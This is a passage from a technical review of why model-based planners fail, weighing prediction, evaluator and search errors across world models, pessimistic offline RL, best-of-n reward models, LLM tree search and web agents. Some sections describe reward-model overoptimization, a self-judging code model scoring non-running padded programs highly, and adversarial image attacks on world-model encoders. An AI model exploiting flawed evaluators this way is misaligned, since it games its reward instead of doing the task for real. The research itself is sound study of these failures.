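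Singh also measured the model's prediction error. After 75 steps, three times the planning horizon, it was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. That test used recorded actions, so it can't rule out large errors on the plans that a search selects. The repaired planner is stronger evidence that the predictions were good enough, because it reached 98% success with the same predictions.

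With the original LeWM weights, the ranking of the two new costs reversed. Singh had trained the first version of the learned cost on encodings of real images, but a planner applies it to predicted encodings. In the reproduction, the real and predicted encodings were similar, and the cost's average error was only 3% higher on the predicted ones. The original model predicts less accurately, and the error rose by 74% on its predictions. On unfamiliar inputs, a linear formula's errors usually grow gradually, while a neural network's can grow abruptly.

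This mismatch explains only part of the reversal. The 34% in the table comes from a second version of the cost, which Singh had also trained on predicted states. Its average error on those states was 8.2 steps, lower than the 12.9 steps of the cost that reached 98% with the other model, so poor average accuracy does not explain the result. The search may have found predicted states where the cost was badly wrong, although Singh did not test this.

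Singh also compared four trained versions of the model. Success with distant goals rose with the rank correlation between encoded and true distances. At correlations of 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, success was 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. The paper's figures do not quite support its further claim that success fell as predictions became more accurate. Among the three versions with a reported prediction error, the least accurate succeeded most often, but the most accurate came second. The versions also differed in several training settings, so the comparison can't show what made the encoded distances better or worse.

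### True dynamics, better starting points and an extra score

Gao and colleagues used the true dynamics in every round of the search and kept the usual distance to the encoded goal. They then made two other changes to the ordinary LeWM planner. In one, the search started from recorded actions taken in a similar situation with a similar goal, instead of from zero. In the other, the planner added a score from an "intuition model", a network trained on demonstrations to judge how well a sequence of actions fits a given start and goal. These are the average success rates over 600 attempts per task:

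| Planner | Two-Room | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM alone | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| With true dynamics | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| With recorded starting actions | 98.2% | 88.3% |
| With the extra score | 98.8% | 76.8% |
| With recorded starting actions and the extra score | 99.2% | 94.7% |

Perfect predictions removed about 31% of the failures on Cube. They removed none on Two-Room, where the small drop in success could be due to chance. A better starting point removed about 65% of the failures on Cube and 85% on Two-Room, with the learned predictions and original cost unchanged.

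The planner made two plans in each attempt, and Gao and colleagues logged a pool of 300 candidates for each plan. In 127 of the 139 failures on Cube with true dynamics, neither pool contained a candidate that would have reached the goal. The same was true of 86 of the 87 failures on Two-Room. Gao and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck.

They also prove a version of Chang and colleagues' point about search failure for actions that vary continuously. Suppose a plan consists of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a randomly placed target. If each trial reveals only success or failure, the chance of finding the target in $n$ trials and one final guess is at most

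$$
(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m ,
$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. With ten numbers, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and the 9,000 candidates that LeWM's planner tries, the chance is about 2 in a million. The result describes a worst case, because a useful cost also shows which failures came close.

Searching for longer did not help either. In one set of 50 Cube attempts, the ordinary planner solved 70% after 15 rounds, 66% after 30 and 68% after 60.

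Even when the logged pool contains no good plans, the evaluator may still be at fault, because a misleading cost can drive CEM away from good plans long before the pool is logged. On Two-Room, the extra score raised success to 98.8% without any change to the starting point, so a different evaluator was enough to prevent most of the failures there. These failures may have required both a poor starting point and a cost that gave the search too little guidance.

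Gao and colleagues did not test true dynamics together with the recorded starting actions, so it is still unknown how much prediction error matters when the search starts from those actions. They also had to exclude PushT from the true-dynamics test because restoring the simulator's state disturbed how it handled collisions. When they worked around this fault, the ordinary planner's success rate in one setting dropped from 94% to 30%.

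### Replaying single failures

*PhyLatent* traces three failed decisions by LeWM on Cube. In one, the search chose a plan that left the cube 10 cm from the goal, although another candidate would have brought it to within 1.5 cm. The researchers ran both plans and encoded the real results. The failed plan had a lower cost (207) than the successful one (345), an evaluator error that would have led the planner to prefer the failed plan even with perfect predictions.

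In another case, the costs computed from the encoded real outcomes ranked the plans correctly, at 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the better one. But the costs computed from the world model's predictions were 3 and 55, which were too low for both plans and much further off for the failed one. When the researchers ran the better plan from the same state, it succeeded.

In the remaining case, a change in the scene's colours or lighting led to a failure, although the robot, cube and goal were in the same places. Restoring the original appearance for only the first planning call produced a success. The encoder supplies both the starting state for the predictions and the goal for the evaluator, so this test can't distinguish prediction errors from evaluator errors.

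The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is. *PhyLatent* also measures how often the encoder ranks physically distant states as closer than physically near ones. On Cube it does so in 45.5% of comparisons, which is hardly better than chance. But the rate is 47.6% on Reacher, where the encoded distance ranked real outcomes almost perfectly in the 300-plan test. The measure is a poor guide to how well the evaluator works during planning, because it compares states from across the whole dataset and first scales every encoding to the same length, which the planner does not do.

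The same paper provides better evidence from a training change that required LeWM's encodings and predictions to retain physical facts, such as the positions of the robot and cube. Success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube and from 83% to 96% on TwoRoom, but fell from 82% to 67% on Reacher, where the encoded distance already worked well. The change affects both the world model and the evaluator, so the gains can't be attributed to either one alone.

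Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for a property of the encodings that correlates with planning success. They trained a small network to infer an action from the encoded images before and after it. Across many versions of LeWM on Cube, this network's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for the accuracy of the model's predictions.

Training new versions of LeWM to make actions easier to infer from real pairs of images raised success on Cube from 74% to 84%. Using predicted pairs instead raised it only to 78%, even though actions became much easier to infer from the model's predictions. A network trained to infer actions from the predicted pairs did much worse on real ones. The world model receives the action as an input, so it can store the action in its prediction without predicting the action's effect correctly.

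This evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues did not replay any candidate plans, and their training also changes the encoder that the evaluator uses. On TwoRoom, every version of the extra training raised success from 87% to at least 92%, but actions became hardly any easier to infer from real images, so something else must have improved.

### The results by task

Most of these experiments used LeWM on the same tasks, which makes it possible to compare them:

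| Task | Prediction | Evaluator | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Real outcomes raise the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.98 | Ranks real outcomes almost perfectly | Recorded starting actions lower success from 83% to 65% |
| PushT | Real outcomes raise the rank correlation from 0.19 to 0.63 | Ranks real outcomes moderately well | Caused most failures in Jia and colleagues' tests |
| TwoRoom, ordinary test | True dynamics do not help | An extra score prevents most failures | A better starting point prevents most failures |
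| TwoRoom, goals 100 steps away | Existing predictions allow 98% success | A new cost raises success from 26% to 98% | Not tested separately |
| Cube | True dynamics prevent about a third of failures | Barely ranks real outcomes at all | A better starting point prevents about two-thirds of failures |

The evidence that prediction errors cause failures is strongest on Reacher, but it comes from rankings. Gao and colleagues did not report the success rate on Reacher with true dynamics, so we don't know how many failures better predictions would prevent there. On PushT, the rankings and the search failures are compatible, because prediction errors can misorder the last 300 plans even when those 300 don't include one that would have worked.

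The two TwoRoom rows show that the source of failure can change with the distance to the goal, even within the same task. It also depends on the world model. On Wall, another task with two rooms and a door, Tian and colleagues traced most of DINO-WM's failures to a prediction error caused by mislabelled data.

### Does the Cube cost work?

Results on Cube from the two largest studies seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues report that ranking plans by distance to the encoded goal put a successful plan first in 95.6% of the pools that contained one. They take this as evidence that ranking was not the problem. In the 300-plan test, the same kind of distance was almost unrelated to how close the cube ended up to the goal.

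Most of the disagreement comes from how Gao and colleagues measured success. In pools with at least one successful plan, about 93% to 95% of all the plans were successful, so picking a plan at random would have found a successful one nearly as often as the cost did. The 95.6% is therefore consistent with either a good cost or a useless one.

Pools like these probably come from easy attempts. On some Cube attempts the cube hardly has to move, so almost any plan that leaves it alone succeeds. *PhyLatent* sorted the attempts by how far the cube had to move. LeWM solved those that required almost no movement, but only 27% of those in the quarter with the longest distances. If Gao and colleagues' attempts were similar, their pools would tend to contain either mostly successes or none, which is what they found.

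The 300-plan test avoids this weakness because it compares physical distances instead of counting successes, and the plans on Cube differed enough to rank. Choosing the 30 physically best plans would have reduced the average error by 0.37 compared with choosing at random. For scale, the chosen plans had an average error of about 1.3. The five models missed most of this improvement even with real outcomes. Ties don't explain this either, because the correlation stayed near zero in a larger set of 155 starts where all 300 results were different.

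But those plans all came from the end of a search, so the test does not show whether the cost is useful earlier on. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that it is. They mixed one recorded plan with 256 random variations of a similar plan and scored them all with LeWM's predictions. On Cube, the recorded plan usually ranked first. The average of 1/rank was 0.92, where 1 would mean first place every time.

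The recorded plan has an advantage in that test because it leads to the scene in the goal image, with both the robot arm and the cube in the right place. The distance between encodings depends on the whole image, while the physical measure counts only the cube. The encoding distance could therefore rank an exact match first and still rank two near misses in the wrong order, for example by placing one where the arm looks right above one where the cube is closer. That would reconcile the two studies, and it fits the replayed case in which the encoder ranked a cube 10 cm from the goal above one at 1.5 cm. None of these studies tested the explanation directly.

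If it is right, some of the 127 Cube failures without a successful candidate began as evaluator errors in earlier rounds. Gao and colleagues could check this with a test like Jia and colleagues'. They would add a working plan to the first round of each failed search, still using the true dynamics, and see whether the plan's cost was low enough for the search to keep it.

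## What pessimism and other remedies reveal about the source of error

Repairing a planner gives less direct evidence about the source of its errors than replaying its candidate plans. If a repair changes only the predictions and the planner then fails less often, bad predictions must have contributed to the failures. But few repairs are that selective. Pessimism, the most common repair, lowers a plan's score where the world model or the evaluator is uncertain, and it can suppress both prediction errors and evaluator errors even when it targets only one of them.

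### Penalizing uncertain predictions

PETS, a planner from 2018, helped make ensembles of world models standard. It trains several networks on different random samples of the same data. The networks usually agree where they were trained on many examples and disagree where they had few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this disagreement, which reflects a lack of data, from randomness in the world, which more data would not remove. PETS rolls out each plan in the networks and averages the returns. If a plan's return is 100 points too high in one of five networks and correct in the others, the average is 20 points too high.

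The planner may still choose that plan. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore added an explicit penalty. MOPO trains a policy inside the world model, but replaces the reward $r$ with

$$
\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),
$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the world model is about the step and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 3. Without a penalty, the program picks the unfamiliar action. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the uncertainty and $\lambda = 2$, the scores become 4 and 2, so it picks the familiar one. The penalty gains 3 points if the unfamiliar action's true reward is 2, but loses 3 points if it is 8.

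The penalty comes from a bound on the return. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the world model, with the same known reward function in both. The difference is exactly

$$
\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \hat{\mathbb E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\Bigr], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb E_{s'\sim \hat f}\,V(s') - \mathbb E_{s'\sim f}\,V(s') .
$$

$\hat{\mathbb E}$ averages over rollouts in the world model, $f$ and $\hat f$ are the real and the learned dynamics, and $V$ is the policy's true value function. $G$ is how much more the predicted next state is worth than the real one, so a wrong prediction does no harm if the two states are equally valuable. If $c\,u$ is always at least as large as $G$, subtracting $\gamma c\,u$ from every reward gives a return that never exceeds the true one. With $\lambda = \gamma c$, the program maximizes this lower bound.

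The guaranteed minimum can be very low. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ must be 99 if $u$ is the transition error, as in the simulation lemma. An error of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1.

Nobody can compute $G$ directly because it requires the value function under the true dynamics, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains. In practice, MOPO uses a rough measure of uncertainty from its ensemble, and researchers tune $\lambda$. The guarantee does not cover this version because all the networks can make the same wrong prediction.

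MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, applies the same caution with a cut-off. Once the ensemble disagrees by more than a set amount, the world model moves the policy to a permanent "halt" state with a very low reward. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's gradual penalty, because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground.

RAMBO, which uses no uncertainty estimate, alternates between training the policy to raise its predicted return and training the world model to lower that return while still fitting the recorded data. The policy therefore has to work in an unfavourable version of the world that is consistent with the data.

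MOBILE measures disagreement in terms of value. It computes a target for the value function from each network's predicted next state and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of these targets. If two networks predict different landing places for a ball but both places are equally valuable, there is no penalty. This penalty is closer to $G$ than MOPO's, but it depends on the learned value function, so evaluator errors can make it too large or too small.

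### What the data has to cover

Pessimism does not need data on everything. Let $\tilde J$ be the return with the penalized reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy for which it is highest, and $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ the total discounted uncertainty along policy $\pi$'s rollouts. If the penalty really does bound the error, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$
J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi) .
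$$

The first step holds because the penalized return never exceeds the true return, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return. In the last step, the penalty lowers the score of $\pi$ by $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$, and prediction error can lower it by the same amount again.

The program therefore does almost as well as any policy that stays where the world model is accurate. If the best policy stays there, regret is small, however little data there is on bad policies. Without pessimism, the world model must be accurate for bad policies too, because the planner may choose one that the model overrates.

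Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) proved a similar result for a method that subtracts an uncertainty term from its value estimates. Uehara and Sun (2021) proved one for choosing the policy that does best under the worst world model consistent with the data. Both guarantees require data on what a good policy does, but not on what every other policy does. If the data doesn't cover the best policy, the guarantees only compare the chosen policy with policies the data covers.

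MOPO's guarantee also assumes that MOPO can find the best policy for the penalized reward. MOPO searches for this policy with a learned value function, and the proof does not account for errors in that function. Such errors caused the collapse that Sims and colleagues observed with the true dynamics.

### Caution about values and rewards

A program with no world model also needs pessimism when it learns from fixed data. Yu and colleagues note that ordinary methods without a world model do badly in this setting because they apply the value function to actions that are not in the data. These methods predict no future states, so prediction error cannot be the cause of their poor performance.

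Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training of the value function $Q$:

$$
\alpha\,\Bigl(\,\text{average } Q \text{ of actions the policy favours} \;-\; \text{average } Q \text{ of recorded actions}\Bigr).
$$

Minimizing this term during training lowers the values of actions that look attractive and raises those of actions in the data. With a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is on average no higher than its true value. COMBO adds a world model and likewise lowers the values of simulated states and actions and raises those of recorded ones, without estimating how uncertain the world model is. EDAC trains an ensemble of value functions, keeps them different from one another and uses the lowest estimate, as RAVL and MRS.Q later did in systems with a world model.

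A planner can also use an ensemble of reward models and average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty where they disagree. All three methods help against errors that differ between the models, but not against errors the models share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 6 points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 8. One model's total error then has a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging ten models reduces it to about 6.5, and adding more models cannot bring it below 6.

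Reward models that learn from the same ratings are likely to share errors. If the raters watch a robot arm through one camera and mistake a hand in front of a block for a grasp, every reward model will learn to reward that pose. Their scores for the pose will agree, so a penalty for disagreement will be close to zero, and a search that uses the penalty can still exploit the pose.

### Both kinds of caution on one benchmark

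Ni and colleagues list scores for these methods on the twelve D4RL datasets of simulated bodies that run or hop. The table gives the average for each kind of data. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy.

| Method | Caution applies to | Random | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Values | 14.0 | 62.8 | 69.5 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
| EDAC | Values | 23.4 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
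| COMBO | Values, with a world model | 21.2 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 101.5 | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | Dynamics | 24.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| MOPO | Dynamics | 25.9 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | Dynamics, weighted by value | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 | 80.0 |

A method's kind of pessimism does not predict its score. EDAC, which has no world model, beats MOPO and RAMBO overall, and MOBILE beats all three. The methods also differ in their networks, training and tuning, so even a clear winner would not have shown which errors mattered.

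A penalty's success doesn't identify the cause of the error either. In the example with two actions, the penalty rules out the unfamiliar action whether the world model predicted the wrong outcome or the value function overrated a correctly predicted outcome. Sims and colleagues found that on D4RL, penalties on the dynamics were correcting values by accident. Boney and colleagues' planner knew the reward function, so their penalty on unfamiliar plans corrected prediction errors instead.

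### Planning without pessimism

A penalty can't distinguish a good but unfamiliar action from a bad one that the model overrates. Ni and colleagues illustrate this problem with a choice between two slot machines over 100 turns. The first machine pays out half the time, and the data covers only that machine. They trained an ensemble of reward models on the data, and its members disagreed about ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the program plays the first machine on every turn, however good the second one is.

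Their alternative is to train a policy that can adapt. Each simulated rollout uses one model from the ensemble, and the policy remembers what has happened so far, so it can learn to try the second machine and keep playing it only if it pays well. Suppose the program tries the second machine ten times and then commits to the better one. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the program wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the program wins about 46 times, only 4 fewer than if it had stayed with the first machine.

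Ni and colleagues' full system applies this idea to robot control and relies on the long rollouts described earlier to limit value overestimation. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but reasonably varied data, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL running and hopping tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method.

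They also put a penalty back into their system and changed nothing else. They scaled the penalty so that a recorded step of average uncertainty loses one point of reward when $\lambda$ is 1.

| Strength of penalty, $\lambda$ | D4RL running and hopping | NeoRL running and hopping | Robot hand | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
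| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

(The last two columns leave out tasks on which the system always scored about zero.)

On D4RL, a mild penalty made no difference once long rollouts had limited value overestimation. That supports Sims and colleagues' view that such penalties mainly correct value estimates on these tasks. But the system still guards against prediction error by ending rollouts where its models' predictions differ too much. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version, using scores from the real task.

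Pessimism produced some large gains that the averages don't show. On one hopping dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but the best penalty strength differed between datasets. Adaptation also explains less of the result than one might expect from the slot machines. Without memory, the system still scored 75.8 on D4RL, and it scored slightly higher on NeoRL. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty where safety matters.

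A program that can act in the real environment can avoid this drawback in another way. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds up the ensemble's disagreement over several steps of a plan. It subtracts the total from the plan's score when the program practises inside the world model, and adds it when the program acts in the real environment. The program therefore tries promising but uncertain actions in the real environment, where it can collect data that corrects its model. With this change, existing methods needed about half as much real experience.

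*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) applies some of this exploration to fixed datasets. One policy explores uncertain regions of the world model, and a second, pessimistic policy learns from the resulting rollouts. This exploration happens only in simulation, so it cannot reveal that a prediction is wrong.

### Retraining the world model

Changing only the prediction network should give cleaner evidence than adding a penalty, because the evaluator stays the same. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* reports such an experiment with DINO-WM. On PointMaze, a maze task, gradient search steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance. With CEM, there was almost no gap between the predicted and real distances, which is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that CEM lost no solved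 problems on that task.

The researchers considered two explanations. The search may reach states that are missing from the training data, or the predicted cost may have so many bumps that the search gets stuck in a poor plan. They tried a remedy for each:

- For online training, they ran the plans from gradient search in the simulator and retrained the model on what really happened.
- For adversarial training, they changed recorded states and actions slightly, in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to predict the original next state anyway.

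They then tested each model on 50 attempts per task, with replanning. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | Gradient search, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | Not tested | 76 | 66 |

Online training did not reduce the gap between predicted and real costs, and the researchers conclude that missing data is not necessarily its cause. The evidence is limited because they retrained for only one pass over the new data, and a search can find new errors in the retrained model. Adversarial training also used more than three times as many recorded sequences as online training on PushT and PointMaze. On Wall, both used the same number, although adversarial training made two passes over them.

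The encoder and the goal distance did not change, so the evaluator cannot explain the gains from adversarial training. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, which suggests less model exploitation. It also reduced search failure by smoothing out many of the poor local solutions where gradient search gets stuck. Either or both of these effects could explain the gains.

*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a smoother model can improve gradient search even when it is less accurate. In the paper's simplest example, a program chooses the angle at which to throw a ball over a wall. The ball sticks if it hits, so the distance jumps at the angle where the ball starts to clear the wall. Gradient search ended 16.85 points short of the best throw when it used the exact formula, and 16.05 points short when it used an ordinary network trained to imitate the formula. With a smoother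 network it ended 3.47 points short, although that network's average error was larger (1.13 instead of 0.71).

The first of these failures comes from the search, because the exact formula makes no prediction errors. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained policies for a simulated four-legged body. Smoother world models predicted less accurately but led to better final policies, although policies improved faster at first with less smooth models. Across five bodies, their method also earned more reward than a similar one that computed its gradients through the true dynamics. Their method did not work well on the body with the most controls, a humanoid with 152.

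The true dynamics can be harder to optimize through than a learned model, as with Palenicek and colleagues' actor expansion. For methods that follow gradients through the dynamics, a test that replaces the learned model with the true dynamics can therefore understate the harm from prediction errors.

### Repairing predictions with human judgement

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose repairing the world model by asking people which of two simulated sequences looks more realistic. In one of their examples, a path through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a valid path takes seven. People judging success at the task may prefer the shorter path, which would reward the exploit, but people judging realism will reject it.

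To train on these judgements, they use the probability that the world model gives to each step. Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over a sequence $\sigma$. The model's probability that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is then

$$
P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}} ,
$$

and training adjusts the world model to make the recorded preferences more likely. The usual method for learning from human preferences has the same form, but with a reward model's score in place of $\ell$. It therefore repairs the evaluator, whereas RENEW repairs the predictions.

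A preference carries little information about a whole transition. On simple puzzles, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 real steps. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons of sequences that begin where an ensemble's predictions differ. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were random.

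In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics stood in for the human judges, and the main results measure prediction accuracy instead of planning success. These results show that preferences can correct predictions, but they don't measure how many bad plans this would prevent. RENEW may also miss errors that the whole ensemble agrees on, since it looks for disagreement.

### Robust encoders

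In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attacks rather than errors that a planner finds by itself. Their attacker slightly changes a camera image so that the encoder mistakes the current state for another one. If the encoder gives two different states the same encoding, no prediction network can be right about both, so adversarial training of the prediction network gave little or no protection. The version of DINO-WM they attacked had already been trained this way.

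Training the encoder to give altered images the same encoding as the originals nearly restored planning success on Wall and PushT. In another world model, tested on Reacher, the attack made the model rank a plan for the wrong state above a plan for the real one in 90% of cases. Retraining the encoder reduced this to 15%.

This evidence comes from attacks, so it does not show that ordinary planning failures begin in the encoder. Repairing the encoder also cannot separate prediction error from evaluator error in these image-based planners, because both the predictions and the score depend on the encoder.

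### Keeping the world model and changing the rest

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) presents LEAP, a system that leaves the LeWM world model unchanged and replaces the search and part of the cost. The search starts from actions proposed by a network trained on demonstrations, improves them by following gradients, and limits them to the allowed range. The new cost keeps the distance between encodings and adds a term that compares physical quantities, such as positions, in the last two predicted states with those of the goal. A small network estimates these quantities from the predicted states.

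In 50 attempts per task, the success rates in percent were:

| Planner | PushT | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM with the original cost | 92 | 62 | 72 | 82 | 77.0 |
| New search with the original cost | 90 | 94 | 86 | 94 | 91.0 |
| New search with the new cost | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 96.5 |

The new search removed about 61% of CEM's failures, and the new cost term removed another 24%. As in the racing example, these shares could differ if the cost term were added first. Pham and Bera also chose the term's weight using these 50-attempt tests. At two of the lower weights they tried, the average fell below 91% because success on Reacher dropped to 68%. The new term also requires numerical facts about the goal, which a goal image alone does not supply.

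Finding better candidates may explain only part of the new search's gain. Because the search starts near demonstrated actions, it may also avoid plans for which the world model is wrong. In one PushT example, CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the expert's 4.75, but its largest action was 2.32 times the size of the expert's. CEM had already found a plan that scored well, so a better starting point may have helped by steering the search away from misleading scores.

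In a separate test with goals 25 steps away and 100 attempts per task, LEAP succeeded 94.8% of the time and CEM 77.5%. LeWM's predictions were therefore good enough to reach nearly all of these goals, as long as the planner chose plans whose outcomes LeWM could predict well.

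## Planners built on language and video models

Most of the planners described so far use one network to predict outcomes and another, or a simple distance, to score them. A large language model can propose actions, predict their outcomes, and score those outcomes. When such a planner fails, the same network may have made errors in more than one of these roles.

### When the answer is the outcome

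The simplest planner of this kind is best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. If the task is to write a summary, the reader receives exactly the text that the reward model scored. The planner has no consequences to predict, so a high score for a bad summary can only be an evaluator error.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller ones to imitate it. As n grew, the small model's score for the winning answer kept rising, but the large model's score could rise and then fall. The gain in true score roughly followed

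$$
R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},
$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that value. Since $d$ is about 1.2 for ten answers and 2.4 for a thousand, a reward model that works best with ten answers would make the best of a thousand no better than a random one.

### How accurate a judge has to be

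A program differs from a summary because its worth depends on what it does when it runs. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had the language model CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs for school maths problems. They compared three ways of using a judge:

- Re-ranking picks the best of five finished programs.
- Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds.
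- Tree search builds a program piece by piece, extending the partial program that scores best.

To control the judge's accuracy, the experiments used an artificial judge that had access to the right answer but reversed its score in a chosen share of cases. Tree search did worse than the other methods when the judge was right at most 80% of the time, and improved sharply at 90%. Once a bad partial program gets a high score, tree search hardly explores anything else. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

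Real judges often fell short of the 90% accuracy threshold. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct one about 76% of the time for database queries, but 94% in maths. Newer models may be accurate enough for both. The threshold was found using the artificial judge, so better judges don't make it out of date, but a different program writer could change it.

These judges read the code without seeing what it did, so some of their mistakes were wrong guesses about the outcome. Chen and colleagues then ran the programs, rejected any that crashed, and showed the judge the results of the rest. On one set of database questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 67% to 90%, which removed about 70% of its errors. In maths it rose only from 72% to 77%, so most errors remained even when the judge could see the results. An evaluator that scores actions instead of outcomes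 has to predict those outcomes implicitly, so some of its mistakes are prediction errors.

The maths problems also produced a clear case of over-optimization. When CodeLlama-13B judged its own revisions, it gave higher scores to programs that were padded with natural-language explanations and no longer ran. Accuracy fell from 39% for the model's ordinary first answers to 10%. Adding a check that the program runs raised accuracy to 42%.

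Chen and colleagues also examined 163 failures by the two more elaborate methods on problems that re-ranking had solved. In 103 of them, the judge ranked a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 60, the search never found a correct program. The sample leaves out problems that re-ranking also failed to solve, so search failures may be more common overall.

### Web agents that simulate the next page

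Some web agents simulate an action's effect before taking it, because actions such as placing an order can be hard to undo. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a shared pattern in which they propose actions, simulate them and score the results.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent of this kind called WebDreamer. A simulator describes in words how each proposed action would change the page. GPT-4o then rates the result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent carries out the action with the best average rating. Gu and colleagues changed the simulator and kept the same judge. These are the success rates in percent on three sets of web tasks:

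| Simulator | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acts directly) | 20.2 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 31.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18.3 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| Dreamer-7B | 24.0 | 35.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 37.0 | 23.6 |

Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B with extra training on 3.1 million web interactions. That training changed only the predictions and raised the success rate on each benchmark by 4 to 5 points, so prediction errors had probably caused some of the failures. But the benchmarks are small, so each gain is only 4 to 11 tasks.

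Scoring the proposed actions without simulating them helped only a little. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking just one ahead. During simulation, the model tended to propose actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them, so all the plans began to look roughly right.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, tested whether GPT-4o chooses a single action better when it sees the real outcomes. They gave it ten possible actions, one of which a person had marked as correct. GPT-4o picked that action 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page that each action led to. Seeing the real outcomes therefore removed 20 of the 47 percentage points of error. Errors in predicting the next page can't explain the remaining 27 points, though some of these may be cases where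 another action was just as good or where the result depended on later steps.

The WMA agent uses a trained Llama model as its simulator. It solved 22.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 17.5% when GPT-4o-mini made the predictions without training and 18.0% with no predicted pages. Replacing the judge made less difference. On the full benchmark, WMA solved 13.5% of tasks with a trained judge and 12.7% with GPT-4o-mini. This small difference doesn't show that the judges were accurate, because they may have been about equally bad.

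Chae and colleagues also sorted 50 wrong predictions by hand. In 42% of them, the simulator described things that would not be there, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a page works, for example by predicting that a search would succeed when old text was still in the search box.

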